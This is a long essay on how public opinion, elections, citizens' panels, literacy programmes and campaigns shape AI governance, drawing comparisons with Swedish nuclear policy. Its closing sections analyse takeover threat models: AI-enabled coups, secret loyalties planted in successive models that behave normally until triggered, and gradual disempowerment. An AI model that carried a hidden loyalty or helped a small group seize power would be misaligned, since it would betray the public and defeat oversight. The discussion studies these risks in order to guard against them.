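The single-choice questions are the better guide to whether AI changed votes, because people act on the issues they rank highest when issues conflict. The CBS exit poll supports this, since most Republican voters said they didn't want a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but many would have done so anyway.

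A small group can still decide a close race. In an electorate of a million, 1% is 10,000 people. If half of them switched parties over AI, the margin would move by 10,000 votes. Brad Carson, the leader of Public First, made this argument before the election when he said that politics involves "stitching together intense voters". He had an incentive to impress donors, but campaigns seemed to agree with him. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democrats' advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI could cause human extinction.

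The advertisements may not have worked. Reason cites an early analysis which found that Democrats who advertised prominently on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more willing to try a new issue. Either way, the comparison does not support the idea that AI won the election for Democrats.

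AI probably had more influence through other issues. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Voters' main complaint about data centres was that they might raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was already the top concern in the NBC poll. A voter angry about her electricity bill might blame a data centre, the utility or the president, but a poll that lists AI and the cost of living separately would count her under the cost of living in each case. Still, the swing to the Democrats was so large that AI is unlikely to have changed who controlled Congress.

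### The accord and the testing framework

The executive branch made the most important federal decisions on frontier AI in 2026 without a vote by Congress or the public. In June, Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026), the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls this a licensing system in practice.

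A regulator's forcing an AI company to withdraw its best products is evidence against industry capture, but it isn't conclusive, because a rule that hurts one company can help its competitors. To judge whether officials were treating the companies alike, outsiders would need to know which models officials test, what the tests are and what happens when a model fails. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration wouldn't release information on its testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

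There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons could teach people how to get around it. But that doesn't explain why the government would need to hide how long a review lasts, who can overrule it or which companies have been through it. Prat and Strömberg's argument for secrecy while officials are deciding also assumes that the information comes out afterwards. The greater danger here is that officials will be able to favour or punish a company without anyone being able to prove it. That is closer to capture of the state's powers than to ordinary regulatory capture, where the worry is that companies will write the rules.

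The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, was public but voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

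The timing makes it hard to credit the accord to public pressure alone. Two weeks earlier, the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Trump responded by denouncing a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) recount in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*. He may have changed course because the election was near and polls showed that people were worried. He may also have wanted to give the companies something short of the law they had asked for. A voluntary agreement was easier for the companies to accept than a statute, despite what their leaders had said in public.

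The task force that oversees this work is unlikely to operate openly. Trump put it under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first meeting, in October, it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. Those are sensible subjects, but outsiders may find the work as hard to check as nuclear policy was in the 1950s.

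Voters can also know little about the people who campaign for their votes. In election week, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, included executives at David Sacks's investment firm. It was well known that Sacks had advised Trump on AI, but few voters could have known about the group's directors before they voted.

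### How far the pressure reached

By the end of 2026, public pressure had clearly changed local decisions about data centres. Its effect on rules for frontier AI, which were not on any of the local ballots, was much less certain.

Restrictions on data centres could nevertheless affect frontier AI indirectly, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity, as Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. But a shortage of computing power would affect both safe and dangerous projects, and might favour companies that had already built their own data centres. It would not change how developers test their models or whether the government can stop a model's release.

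The election may have a larger effect through Congress. Hashim expects a law requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models to pass in early 2027, partly because legislators now have less reason to fear Leading the Future. He also thinks any preemption in it will be narrower than the industry had hoped. The law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In November, California officials also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. If either proposal becomes law, it will be partly because of public concern, and partly because of the specialists who drafted it and the companies that wanted stricter rules.

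## Study circles, citizens' panels and campaigns

Most of the people who voted on data centres in 2026 became involved because somebody wanted to build one near them, not because they had set out to study AI policy. Few people will come across the rules for testing frontier models in that way, so public understanding of those rules would have to come from a deliberate effort by governments, companies or campaigners. Sweden made one of the largest such efforts in the 1970s, on nuclear power.

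### Sweden's study circles

Ragnarson (1980), in *Before & After*, dates Sweden's real decision to adopt nuclear power to about 1965, when technologists and Parliament made it while the public showed almost no interest. In 1970 and 1971 every party supported a plan for eleven reactors. That agreement ended in 1973, when the Centre Party, traditionally the farmers' party, came out against the programme. Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics who had sat on the board of the state-backed reactor company, had helped to convince the party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin.

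In 1974 the Social Democratic government began paying for study circles on energy, small groups of adults who met regularly to read about and discuss the subject. The associations that ran them had ties to different political movements, including organised labour and the Centre Party, so the government did not control everything people read. About 80,000 people took part. Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak, who compared nuclear debates in several European countries, reported that many participants were still undecided at the end.

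The participants were volunteers, so they were probably not typical of the public. In *The Emergence and Impact of Participatory Ideas on Swedish Planning*, Miller (1979) reviewed schemes from the same decade that let Swedes comment on local building plans. Most participants were middle-aged, middle-class men who already belonged to organisations and could probably have made themselves heard anyway. The schemes rarely changed more than details of the plans.

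National opinion on nuclear power did change while the circles were meeting. The following figures for the whole public are derived from two comparable polls cited in Holmberg and Hedberg's *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*.

| Poll | For expanding nuclear power | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| January 1975 | 21% | 44% | 35% |

The study circles can't have caused much of this directly, because their 80,000 participants were less than 2% of Swedish adults. The oil crisis had put energy on the front pages, and the parties, environmental groups and power companies were all campaigning. The parties seem to have had the most influence. In 1974 supporters of the Centre Party and the Social Democrats held very similar views on nuclear power, but their views diverged after the two parties took opposite positions in the spring of 1975.

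Parliament approved 13 reactors that May, although most people with an opinion were against expansion. Planners had expected 24 a few years earlier, but the number fell, partly because Parliament now expected demand for electricity to grow more slowly. In the 1976 election, Fälldin campaigned against nuclear power and ended more than 40 years of Social Democratic government. But his coalition partners wanted reactors, and he soon let another one start up.

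### The referendum of 1980

Swedish opponents of nuclear power began collecting signatures for a referendum in March 1979. The parties that supported nuclear power had always said the subject was too complicated for one. Then the accident at Three Mile Island happened, and within about a week the Social Democratic leader, Olof Palme, changed his mind. The Conservatives and Liberals followed. In Kirchhof (2020), *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, the historian Arne Kaijser explains that a referendum let these parties keep the accident out of that September's general election.

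The party leaders also wrote the options, which Swedes called "lines". Six reactors were running at the time, and six more were finished or under construction.

| Option | Main supporters | What it proposed | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Conservatives | Use all twelve reactors, then phase them out when the need for electricity allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | Social Democrats, Liberals | The same, with public ownership and restrictions on electric heating | 39.1% |
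| Line 3 | Centre Party, Communists, anti-nuclear campaigners | Close the six working reactors within ten years and open no more | 38.7% |

Another 3.3% of voters returned blank ballots, and turnout was about 76%.

The campaigners had expected a simple choice between phasing out nuclear power and expanding it. According to *Saving Swedish Energy Policy* (Lofstedt 1992), the ballot had three options because the Social Democrats did not want to share one with the Conservatives. Their Norwegian counterparts had done so in the 1972 referendum on joining the European Common Market, and warned that it could lose them voters. The option the Social Democrats backed, Line 2, also let them present themselves as the sensible middle.

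The Swedish ballot had no option to keep nuclear power permanently. One could therefore say that 58% of voters had backed six more reactors, or that 97% had backed an eventual end to nuclear power. In *The Swedish Public and Nuclear Energy* (1980), the pollster Hans Zetterberg argued that the politicians who wrote the ballot had defeated the nuclear industry before the vote.

Hundreds of thousands of people took part in the campaign, and Line 3's activists formed their own study circles. But the campaign did little to spread the arguments. In October 1979, before the official campaigns began, 83% of adults could already name an argument for nuclear power without prompting, and 91% could name one against it. Zetterberg found no sign that particular arguments reached more people after that, although some became more convincing to those who had heard them. By the time of the vote, only about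 half the electorate felt they knew enough.

After the referendum, between 75% and 90% of voters could say which line each of the five parties in parliament had supported. This political knowledge gave them a cue to follow. About three-quarters of people voted for their own party's line. Holmberg and Hedberg found that about four in five of those who changed their minds between the 1979 election and the referendum moved towards their party's position.

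Supporters of nuclear power gained most of their ground before the official campaign. Between September and December 1979, their share in Zetterberg's polls rose from 41% to 48%, while their opponents' share fell from 44% to 37%. An industry group, which also paid for some of those polls, was advertising almost unopposed at the time. The parties were campaigning too, so we can't tell how much the advertising contributed.

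The gains didn't last. Opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters by 5 percentage points in 1979. Supporters led by 9 points around the referendum, but by 1982 opponents were ahead again, by 6 points. Many of those who switched back were Social Democrats who had disliked nuclear power all along but voted for Line 2 out of party loyalty. Interest in the subject also faded quickly. Most anti-nuclear activists gave up, and strikes and economic problems replaced reactors in the news.

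### What became of the vote

The referendum was advisory, but politicians initially treated it as binding. Fälldin, who was prime minister again, said on television that he still opposed nuclear power but "my conscience is not the decisive factor" (Time, *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe*). Within weeks his government let the four finished reactors load fuel. In June 1980 Parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing all twelve reactors, a date that had not appeared on the ballot. It based this date on the assumptions that reactors would last 25 years and that the last ones would open in 1985.

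The conditions attached to Line 2, the most popular option, fared worse, and the people who voted for it got the reactors without them. By 1985 Sweden was producing three times as much nuclear power as at the time of the vote, more than it could easily sell. The state power company cut its prices, and about half of the new electricity went into heating houses, a use Line 2 was supposed to restrict. Private companies kept their stakes in the reactors, and from the mid-1990s German and Finnish companies became major owners, though Zetterberg had thought the ownership clause would make little practical difference.

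Policy on the phase-out changed repeatedly for decades. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, won Parliament's approval to start closing reactors in the mid-1990s and called the decision "irreversible". Industry and the trade unions objected that it would lead to job losses. In 1990 the government gave her energy brief to Rune Molin, a union leader who had been Line 2's main spokesman, and the following year three parties postponed the closures indefinitely. Two reactors closed, in 1999 and 2005, but ten were still running in 2010, when Parliament voted to allow new reactors to replace old ones.

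Lofstedt concluded that the public's influence on energy policy was more theoretical than practical. He pointed out that 83% of Swedish voters had chosen in 1955 to keep driving on the left, and that the government moved them to the right in 1967 anyway. But he also cited polls from 1990 and 1991 in which 57% wanted to use nuclear power until 2010 or longer, so the postponement hardly defied public opinion. The government went against it more clearly when it carried out the phase-out. In 2004, shortly before the second reactor closed, 60% of Swedes thought closing it was a bad idea and 29% a good one.

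A referendum on a more specific question can have a more lasting result. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a single finished nuclear plant, and it never opened.

Swedes living near proposed nuclear waste sites also had more lasting success than the national campaigners. In 1980 a drilling team arrived at a hill called Kynnefjäll to test the rock for a waste store. Local people turned the team away and guarded the site for 20 years. Other protest groups formed a network and recruited university geologists to challenge the store's design. The waste company eventually decided to build only where the municipality agreed. By 2009 two towns that already had nuclear plants were competing for the project. These residents had a specific proposal to judge, and their municipality was eventually able to refuse it.

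### Citizens' panels on AI

Organisers of citizens' panels choose participants at random or to match the population, to try to avoid the bias that Miller found. The participants learn about a subject, discuss it and then give their views. Three exercises on AI have published results.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Participants | Who had to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel, February to April 2024 | The Belgian government | 60 residents, chosen by lot | Nobody |
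| Meta community forum, October 2023 | Meta, working with Stanford University | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Nobody |
| Anthropic's collective constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit | About 1,000 Americans with some knowledge of generative AI | Nobody |

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union when its 60-person panel met, and it wanted to tell other governments what ordinary people thought about AI. The panel wrote recommendations over three weekends, so the results are better evidence of what its members could agree on than of how much their opinions changed. The timing also limited what the panel could achieve, because negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU AI Act in December 2023 and the European Parliament passed it in March 2024, while the panel was still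 meeting.

Meta's forum provides better evidence on changes of opinion. Researchers at Stanford surveyed participants before and after they received balanced briefing material, talked in small online groups and questioned experts, and compared their answers with those of a control group that had not taken part. Participants became somewhat more favourable to AI. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or behave in human-like ways, provided users know about it.

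Meta may have found this useful in designing its products, but it had asked how chatbots should behave, not whether anyone outside the company should be able to overrule it, what data it may collect or who should pay if a chatbot does harm. Good briefing material and a representative sample can't make up for leaving the company's own power out of the questions.

Anthropic went further by training a model on the public's answers. It already trained its model Claude on a written list of principles, called a constitution. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a new constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution, but it put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A small model trained on the public's constitution did about as well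 on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in a standard test.

This method leaves out whatever people disagree about. For example, participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither view went into the constitution. Many of the hardest questions in AI policy also divide people. Anthropic was also free to decide what to do with the results. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial models.

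All three exercises suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but about 2,600 participants are too few to change what a country knows or how it votes. To have a wider effect, a panel needs a link to a decision. Ireland provided one when it asked an assembly of 99 citizens about abortion in 2016 and 2017. The assembly recommended liberalising the law, a parliamentary committee took up its report, and in 2018 voters removed the constitutional ban by a two-to-one majority. No government has yet given a citizens' panel on AI a similar route to a binding vote.

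### What AI literacy programmes teach

Literacy programmes can reach far more people than panels. Canada announced one in September 2026, so it is too early to know what people will remember from it. Older programmes mostly aim to help people use AI well, which is reasonable but different from helping them judge who governs it.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI systems understand them well enough. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must therefore train its loan officers. The officers may learn to spot the system's mistakes, which could help applicants indirectly. But this rule does not require the bank to tell an applicant how the system judged her or where she can complain. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed weakening the requirement so that governments would encourage such training but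 companies would not have to provide it.

AI companies also fund AI education. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give \$23 million to an academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. All three companies sell products that schools might buy, and a teacher who has learned to plan lessons with a chatbot is more likely to want one.

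Critics can point to the Atomic Energy Commission's school films, which left out the agency's own conflict of interest. A course on AI could likewise be accurate in every sentence but leave out AI companies' conflicts of interest. Pupils might learn to write a good prompt and check the answer for errors without learning that the company behind the chatbot lobbies on the laws that apply to it. They might also conclude that careless users are mainly to blame for harm from AI.

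Defenders of these programmes reasonably reply that teachers already have to deal with pupils who use chatbots, that few education budgets include money for training, and that the union can refuse material it considers biased. People who have seen a chatbot invent a source may also be less easily impressed by the company that made it. Research by Tully and her colleagues supports this to some extent, since people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. If teaching people about AI makes them less keen, the training these companies fund could make their customers more sceptical.

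Both sides could be right, since the defenders are talking about technical literacy and the critics about political knowledge. A programme could cover both at little extra cost. In one lesson, pupils might follow a real bill through a legislature and compare what the companies asked for with what the final law required. Sweden's use of rival associations suggests a way to guard against bias: a school could take its material on that bill from both a company and one of its critics.

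### Campaigns aimed at voters and legislators

Campaigners try to change what people think or do about AI much faster than schools can. In the best-known early attempt, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 to ask laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No major laboratory paused, but the letter got a lot of news coverage and may have helped put AI risk on politicians' agendas. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the later interest it caused.

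Experiments on other subjects give reasons to doubt that campaigns persuade many voters. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that canvassing, letters, advertising and similar contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Contact long before an election sometimes persuaded people, but the effect usually faded before voting day. Most people already knew which party they preferred, as did most Swedes in 1980. A campaign on a newer issue might do better, especially if the parties have not yet taken sides.

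Legislators are a much smaller audience, and learning what voters think sometimes changes how they vote. In an experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, constituents telephoned randomly chosen members of Michigan's legislature in support of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a member about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some legislators the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

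Professional lobbying for good causes may do less than expected. Michael Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four experiments in two state legislatures in which advocacy groups lobbied some randomly chosen members and not others. On average, the lobbying made no detectable difference. The groups had modest resources, so the result might not apply to a large company with a permanent staff. But it suggests that evidence of what voters want can influence legislators who have already heard many arguments.

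ControlAI, a British campaign group, briefed more than 70 legislators on AI between late 2024 and the spring of 2025 and reported that few of them had known much about the risks beforehand. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The group reported these results itself, and signing such a call commits a politician to very little. Still, the briefings reached people who could vote on a law, at a tiny fraction of the cost of informing the electorate.

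### Whether to persuade the public or work with insiders

People who want stronger AI rules disagree about where to put their effort. Some think they should win over the public, because politicians will not resist a rich industry unless they expect to lose votes by giving in. Others would rather quietly help officials and legislative staff write good rules.

In the disputes over reactor emergency cooling and over the Volcker Rule, a few specialists got regulators to engage with technical objections, which gives the second group some support. Insiders can also work on details that no poll will cover, such as how soon a company must report a dangerous failure.

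They also worry that mass attention will divide people by party. Swedish voters divided quickly once their parties disagreed. If one American party championed strict AI rules, supporters of the other might come to oppose the rules without learning anything new about AI.

An alarmed public might also demand blunt rules. A 2010 deadline for closing every reactor applied regardless of how safe each one was or what would replace it. Some of the local measures passed in 2026 ban all data centres, including any that would use little water and pay for their own power. A law written in a panic after an AI accident might restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

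Supporters of public campaigns can answer that the Swedish parliament chose that deadline, not the voters, and did so after party leaders had written a ballot that made the choice unclear. Rules made in private can also be blunt, or precise in ways that suit the industry. Insiders who depend on good relations with officials may become reluctant to criticise them and come to share their outlook.

Insider work can even look like capture. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit with funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices. Critics complained that a billionaire's foundation was steering Congress towards distant dangers and rules that might favour leading companies. The institute's defenders replied that Congress badly needed technical staff and that the advisers answered to the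 legislators they worked for. Few voters knew the advisers existed, so most had no way to judge which side was right.

California tried both approaches within about a year. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. The bill became a national controversy. Film actors and some well-known AI researchers supported it, while most large technology companies opposed it. Polls generally found that Californians were in favour, although the companies' allies objected to how some pollsters had worded the question. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness about safety, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious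 incidents. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law along the lines of the report.

Advocates of insider work can argue that the public fight failed and that the experts' report led to a law Governor Newsom could sign. Public campaigners can reply that he would probably never have asked for the report without the fight. The industry gained something from both stages, since the law that passed requires less of developers than the bill he vetoed.

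The two approaches might work best together if campaigners directed public attention to a particular decision once specialists had a proposal ready. Senator Kefauver's staff did this with the thalidomide story in 1962. It is harder with AI, because campaigners can't choose when an accident will happen, and a bill that is ready one year may be out of date the next.

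## Whether an informed public would keep its power under advanced AI

Public campaigns and quiet insider work both rely on officials and companies having something to lose. Sweden's party leaders accepted a referendum to protect their votes, and American software firms fought the Clipper chip to protect their foreign sales. Advanced AI could make companies and governments less dependent on the public if it took over the work that companies now pay people to do and governments now tax. Nobody has seen such an economy, so the case for worrying about it rests on reasoning, historical comparisons and invented scenarios. That makes it much less certain than a finding about Ugandan school grants or a vote in Congress.

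### How people could lose leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. Governments and markets also depend on people's labour, taxes and military service, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably content even without that deliberate influence. For example, a shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages of her own to spend.

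Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending. A strike that halts half of this activity costs the government 40% of its revenue for as long as it lasts. Now suppose AI companies pay most of the taxes and only 10% of revenue comes from ordinary people. The same strike costs 5%. The strikers may understand the government's policies perfectly in both cases, but the second government can wait for them to give up.

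Votes don't lose their value in the same way. In the election models, a retired or unemployed voter counts as much as a worker, because parties need her vote, not her taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues similarly against fears of disempowerment that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Anyone who thinks informed voters would lose their power therefore has to explain how elections could stop happening or stop deciding important issues.

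### Elections that decide less and less

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, described in an interview with 80,000 Hours how the public in the United States could lose its power without a coup. In her scenario, AI first takes over most work, so income goes to the owners of AI instead of to workers. Today, a billionaire who wants something done has to find, persuade and manage people, but a company with enough computing power could copy AI workers almost at once. The richest companies would get more done, earn more and pull further ahead.

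Elections continue in this story, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with more and more help from AI systems made by big technology companies. The systems are biased towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Most voters have no job and live on payments from the state, so candidates compete to offer the largest payments. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else reads and believes.

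Public understanding would help most while the parties were still choosing candidates. Voters who knew which company's system had screened the candidates could demand a different system or back an outsider. But they would have to care about this more than about their payments, and Hadshar fears that many would not. In October 2026 Americans were already about three times as likely to name the cost of living as a top issue as they were to name AI. If voters understood the bargain and preferred the payments, knowing more would not change their choice.

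Public understanding would come too late once people relied on AI companies to tell them what was happening. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and another company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A government council that runs on Apex's systems warns of economic collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of these are weaker versions of the two companies' models and argue for it. The story illustrates how the steps might fit together but isn't evidence that they are likely.

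Its weakest point may be the assumption that the winners would meet little resistance. Politicians, rival companies and other billionaires would lose power too, and in the earlier cases critics often won when powerful interests disagreed. Hadshar replies that elites often neglect their own long-term interests, and that AI might make anyone with capital rich enough to stop objecting. But rivals who accepted such a deal would need some way to enforce it after they had given up their power, and at least some would probably realise this.

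### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider open seizures of power in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup leader normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. If AI systems replaced them, the leader would need only to control the systems. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could give them a secret loyalty. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the AI that was best at hacking, strategy and designing weapons.

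An executive could tell his company's AI to build a secret loyalty to him into its successor, which would do the same to the model after that. The company could then sell these models to the army and the ministries, where they would behave normally until he needed them. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if the company were far ahead of its competitors, its own systems might be the only ones powerful enough to inspect its products.

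People plotting a coup wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by convincing everyone else that they had already won. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies usually buy new technology slowly. Hadshar finds this slowness less reassuring than it sounds, because an army with little practice in vetting AI might rush to adopt a lot of it, especially if a rival country seemed to be ahead.

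Voters don't need to know how a model works to help prevent a coup by a leader who controls military AI. Whether an army's AI should refuse an illegal order from the president is as easy to understand as the 1945 question of whether soldiers or civilians should control nuclear research. Legislators could write the answer into the rules for buying military AI, but they would have to do so before a leader had enough loyal systems to enforce his orders. Public understanding also wouldn't help against a hidden loyalty that the best auditors couldn't find, although voters could insist beforehand on audits and on more than one supplier.

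Soldiers and company employees are also members of the public, which is a good reason to spread understanding beyond specialists. An instruction to make a model loyal to one person might pass through engineers, managers and officers, and nobody can predict which of them will see it. Any of them who recognised what it meant could refuse or report it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours puts the number needed to run Amazon at 1.5 million. If AI replaced most of a workforce like that, far fewer people would have the chance to object. Those who remained would also need legal protection, because employers could still fire people who understood an order and refused it.

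### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the public could lose power even if no one sets out to take it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a faster rival that doesn't. A government that keeps human administrators and soldiers may fear falling behind other countries. As people earn less, they matter less as customers and taxpayers, while companies can spend their growing wealth on persuading politicians and the public to support further automation. AI systems might end up making most of the important decisions, with neither the public nor a small group of people in charge.

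*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that handing work to machines becomes dangerous when people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. A city that lets AI plan its bus routes has lost little if the council can change the routes or go back to human planners. It would be worse off if nobody working there could still judge the plans, or if the company supplying the AI could refuse to change them.

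Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stop a gradual loss of influence just by noticing it. People might see little cause for alarm, because the economy could be growing, crime falling and public services improving while they lost influence. Even if the public saw the problem clearly, a country that limited AI on its own might fall behind countries that didn't, so understanding in one country would make little difference without an agreement between several. Understanding would also come too late if AI-made news and entertainment had already changed what people wanted, which is why Kulveit and colleagues are unsure that even direct democracy would help. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

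*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats policy myopia as the main mechanism by which people gradually lose power. Policy myopia is the tendency of officials to deal with prominent but minor problems and neglect serious ones that few people notice. Standard accounts attribute it to a lack of attention, while the paper describes it as institutional. Each decision that bypasses people leaves institutions less able to judge the next one. Eventually voters still have their formal rights, but nobody has the expertise or standing to contest the AI's decisions. This would resemble an extreme form of quiet politics, but drawing attention to a neglected issue might not be enough to reverse it. People would need to keep making some of these decisions themselves, because a public that had learned about AI in school could still get out of practice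 and lose the ability to govern it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like these assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some force, because AI development depends on chips, electricity and land, and the local votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small sign that the public can obstruct it. It is also hard to say when most people's labour might lose its value. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which jobs are vulnerable.

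### The comparison with oil states

Oil-funded states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing example of governments that don't need their citizens' work. As Kulveit and colleagues explain, people who pay no taxes tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A citizen of such a state may know exactly who gets the money and still be unable to change that.

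Norway has a lot of oil and a healthy democracy. Perhaps its institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might also cope with AI. Or perhaps Norway depends less on oil. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar estimated from memory that oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If this share is what matters, strong institutions might not be enough once nearly all revenue came from AI. There are too few countries to compare to tell which explanation is right.

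The comparison fails in one important way because a government can tax or own the oil under its territory, while AI profits can move abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which income shifts from workers to capital and intellectual property that foreigners may own. It puts the tax on a worker at about a third of the cost of employing her, while governments tax the profit from replacing her much more lightly. If a company replaces a worker who costs \$60,000 a year, the government loses about \$20,000 in annual tax revenue and may recover only a fraction of it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also warns that payroll tax revenue may shrink just as more people need support.

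A government in that position would be short of money, unlike a rich oil state, and might offer AI companies favourable rules to keep them in the country. That would be closer to ordinary regulatory capture. The government would also depend for longer on the people who still had jobs and paid taxes, so citizens might keep more leverage than the comparison with oil suggests.

In another respect, the comparison with oil states is too reassuring, because even the most oppressive oil state needs people to staff its police, army and ministries, and a fully automated state would not. AI companies, however, sell many products to the public, whereas most of an oil state's customers live abroad. Well-informed customers could therefore hurt an AI company by leaving it, at least until most of its income came from governments and other businesses.

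### What the public could find out in time

Companies already use some AI models that they haven't released, so someone who judges AI by the chatbot on her phone may underestimate what companies can do with it. That gap could grow quickly if AI began designing better AI. In the Apex story, the leading company's rivals are only months behind, whereas Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and regulators took more than three years to write the Volcker Rule.

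Hadshar expects outsiders to have trouble finding out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals companies and officials have made. Even well-connected people might not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent loss of their own power. The Trump administration's refusal to release its framework for testing AI models is a mild example of this difficulty. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, would fail if they didn't know what the strongest systems were doing or who gave them orders.

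Large data centres are hard to hide because they are visible and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders could estimate roughly how much computing power a company had. But they couldn't tell whether its models were answering customers' questions, designing their successors or advising a minister. To find out, they would need inspections, disclosure laws or an employee willing to talk.

Public understanding would help more if AI progress is slow, because people would have time to notice a change, argue about it and vote. Hadshar still worries about slower change, partly because it would give powerful groups more time to influence what people believe. If one company or government gained an overwhelming lead within a few months, the public could rely only on the rules and institutions it already had.

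### Using leverage while it lasts

If the public is likely to lose leverage later, it has a reason to use it now. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and argues that legislators should pass it before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Some workers might even gain power for a while. AI may take over office work before it can do much manual work, and people who can still do what AI can't might then command higher wages. Hadshar suggests using such a period to strengthen institutions.

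Early decisions sometimes last. The United States has kept nuclear safety regulation separate from the promotion of nuclear power since 1975. But Sweden dropped the conditions attached to its most popular referendum option within a few years, even though its politicians still needed votes. A promise to share AI's profits would be easy to break once the people it protected had nothing to withhold. Early laws would probably protect people for longer if they divided power, for example by requiring the government to buy AI from several companies and letting courts inspect how officials used it.

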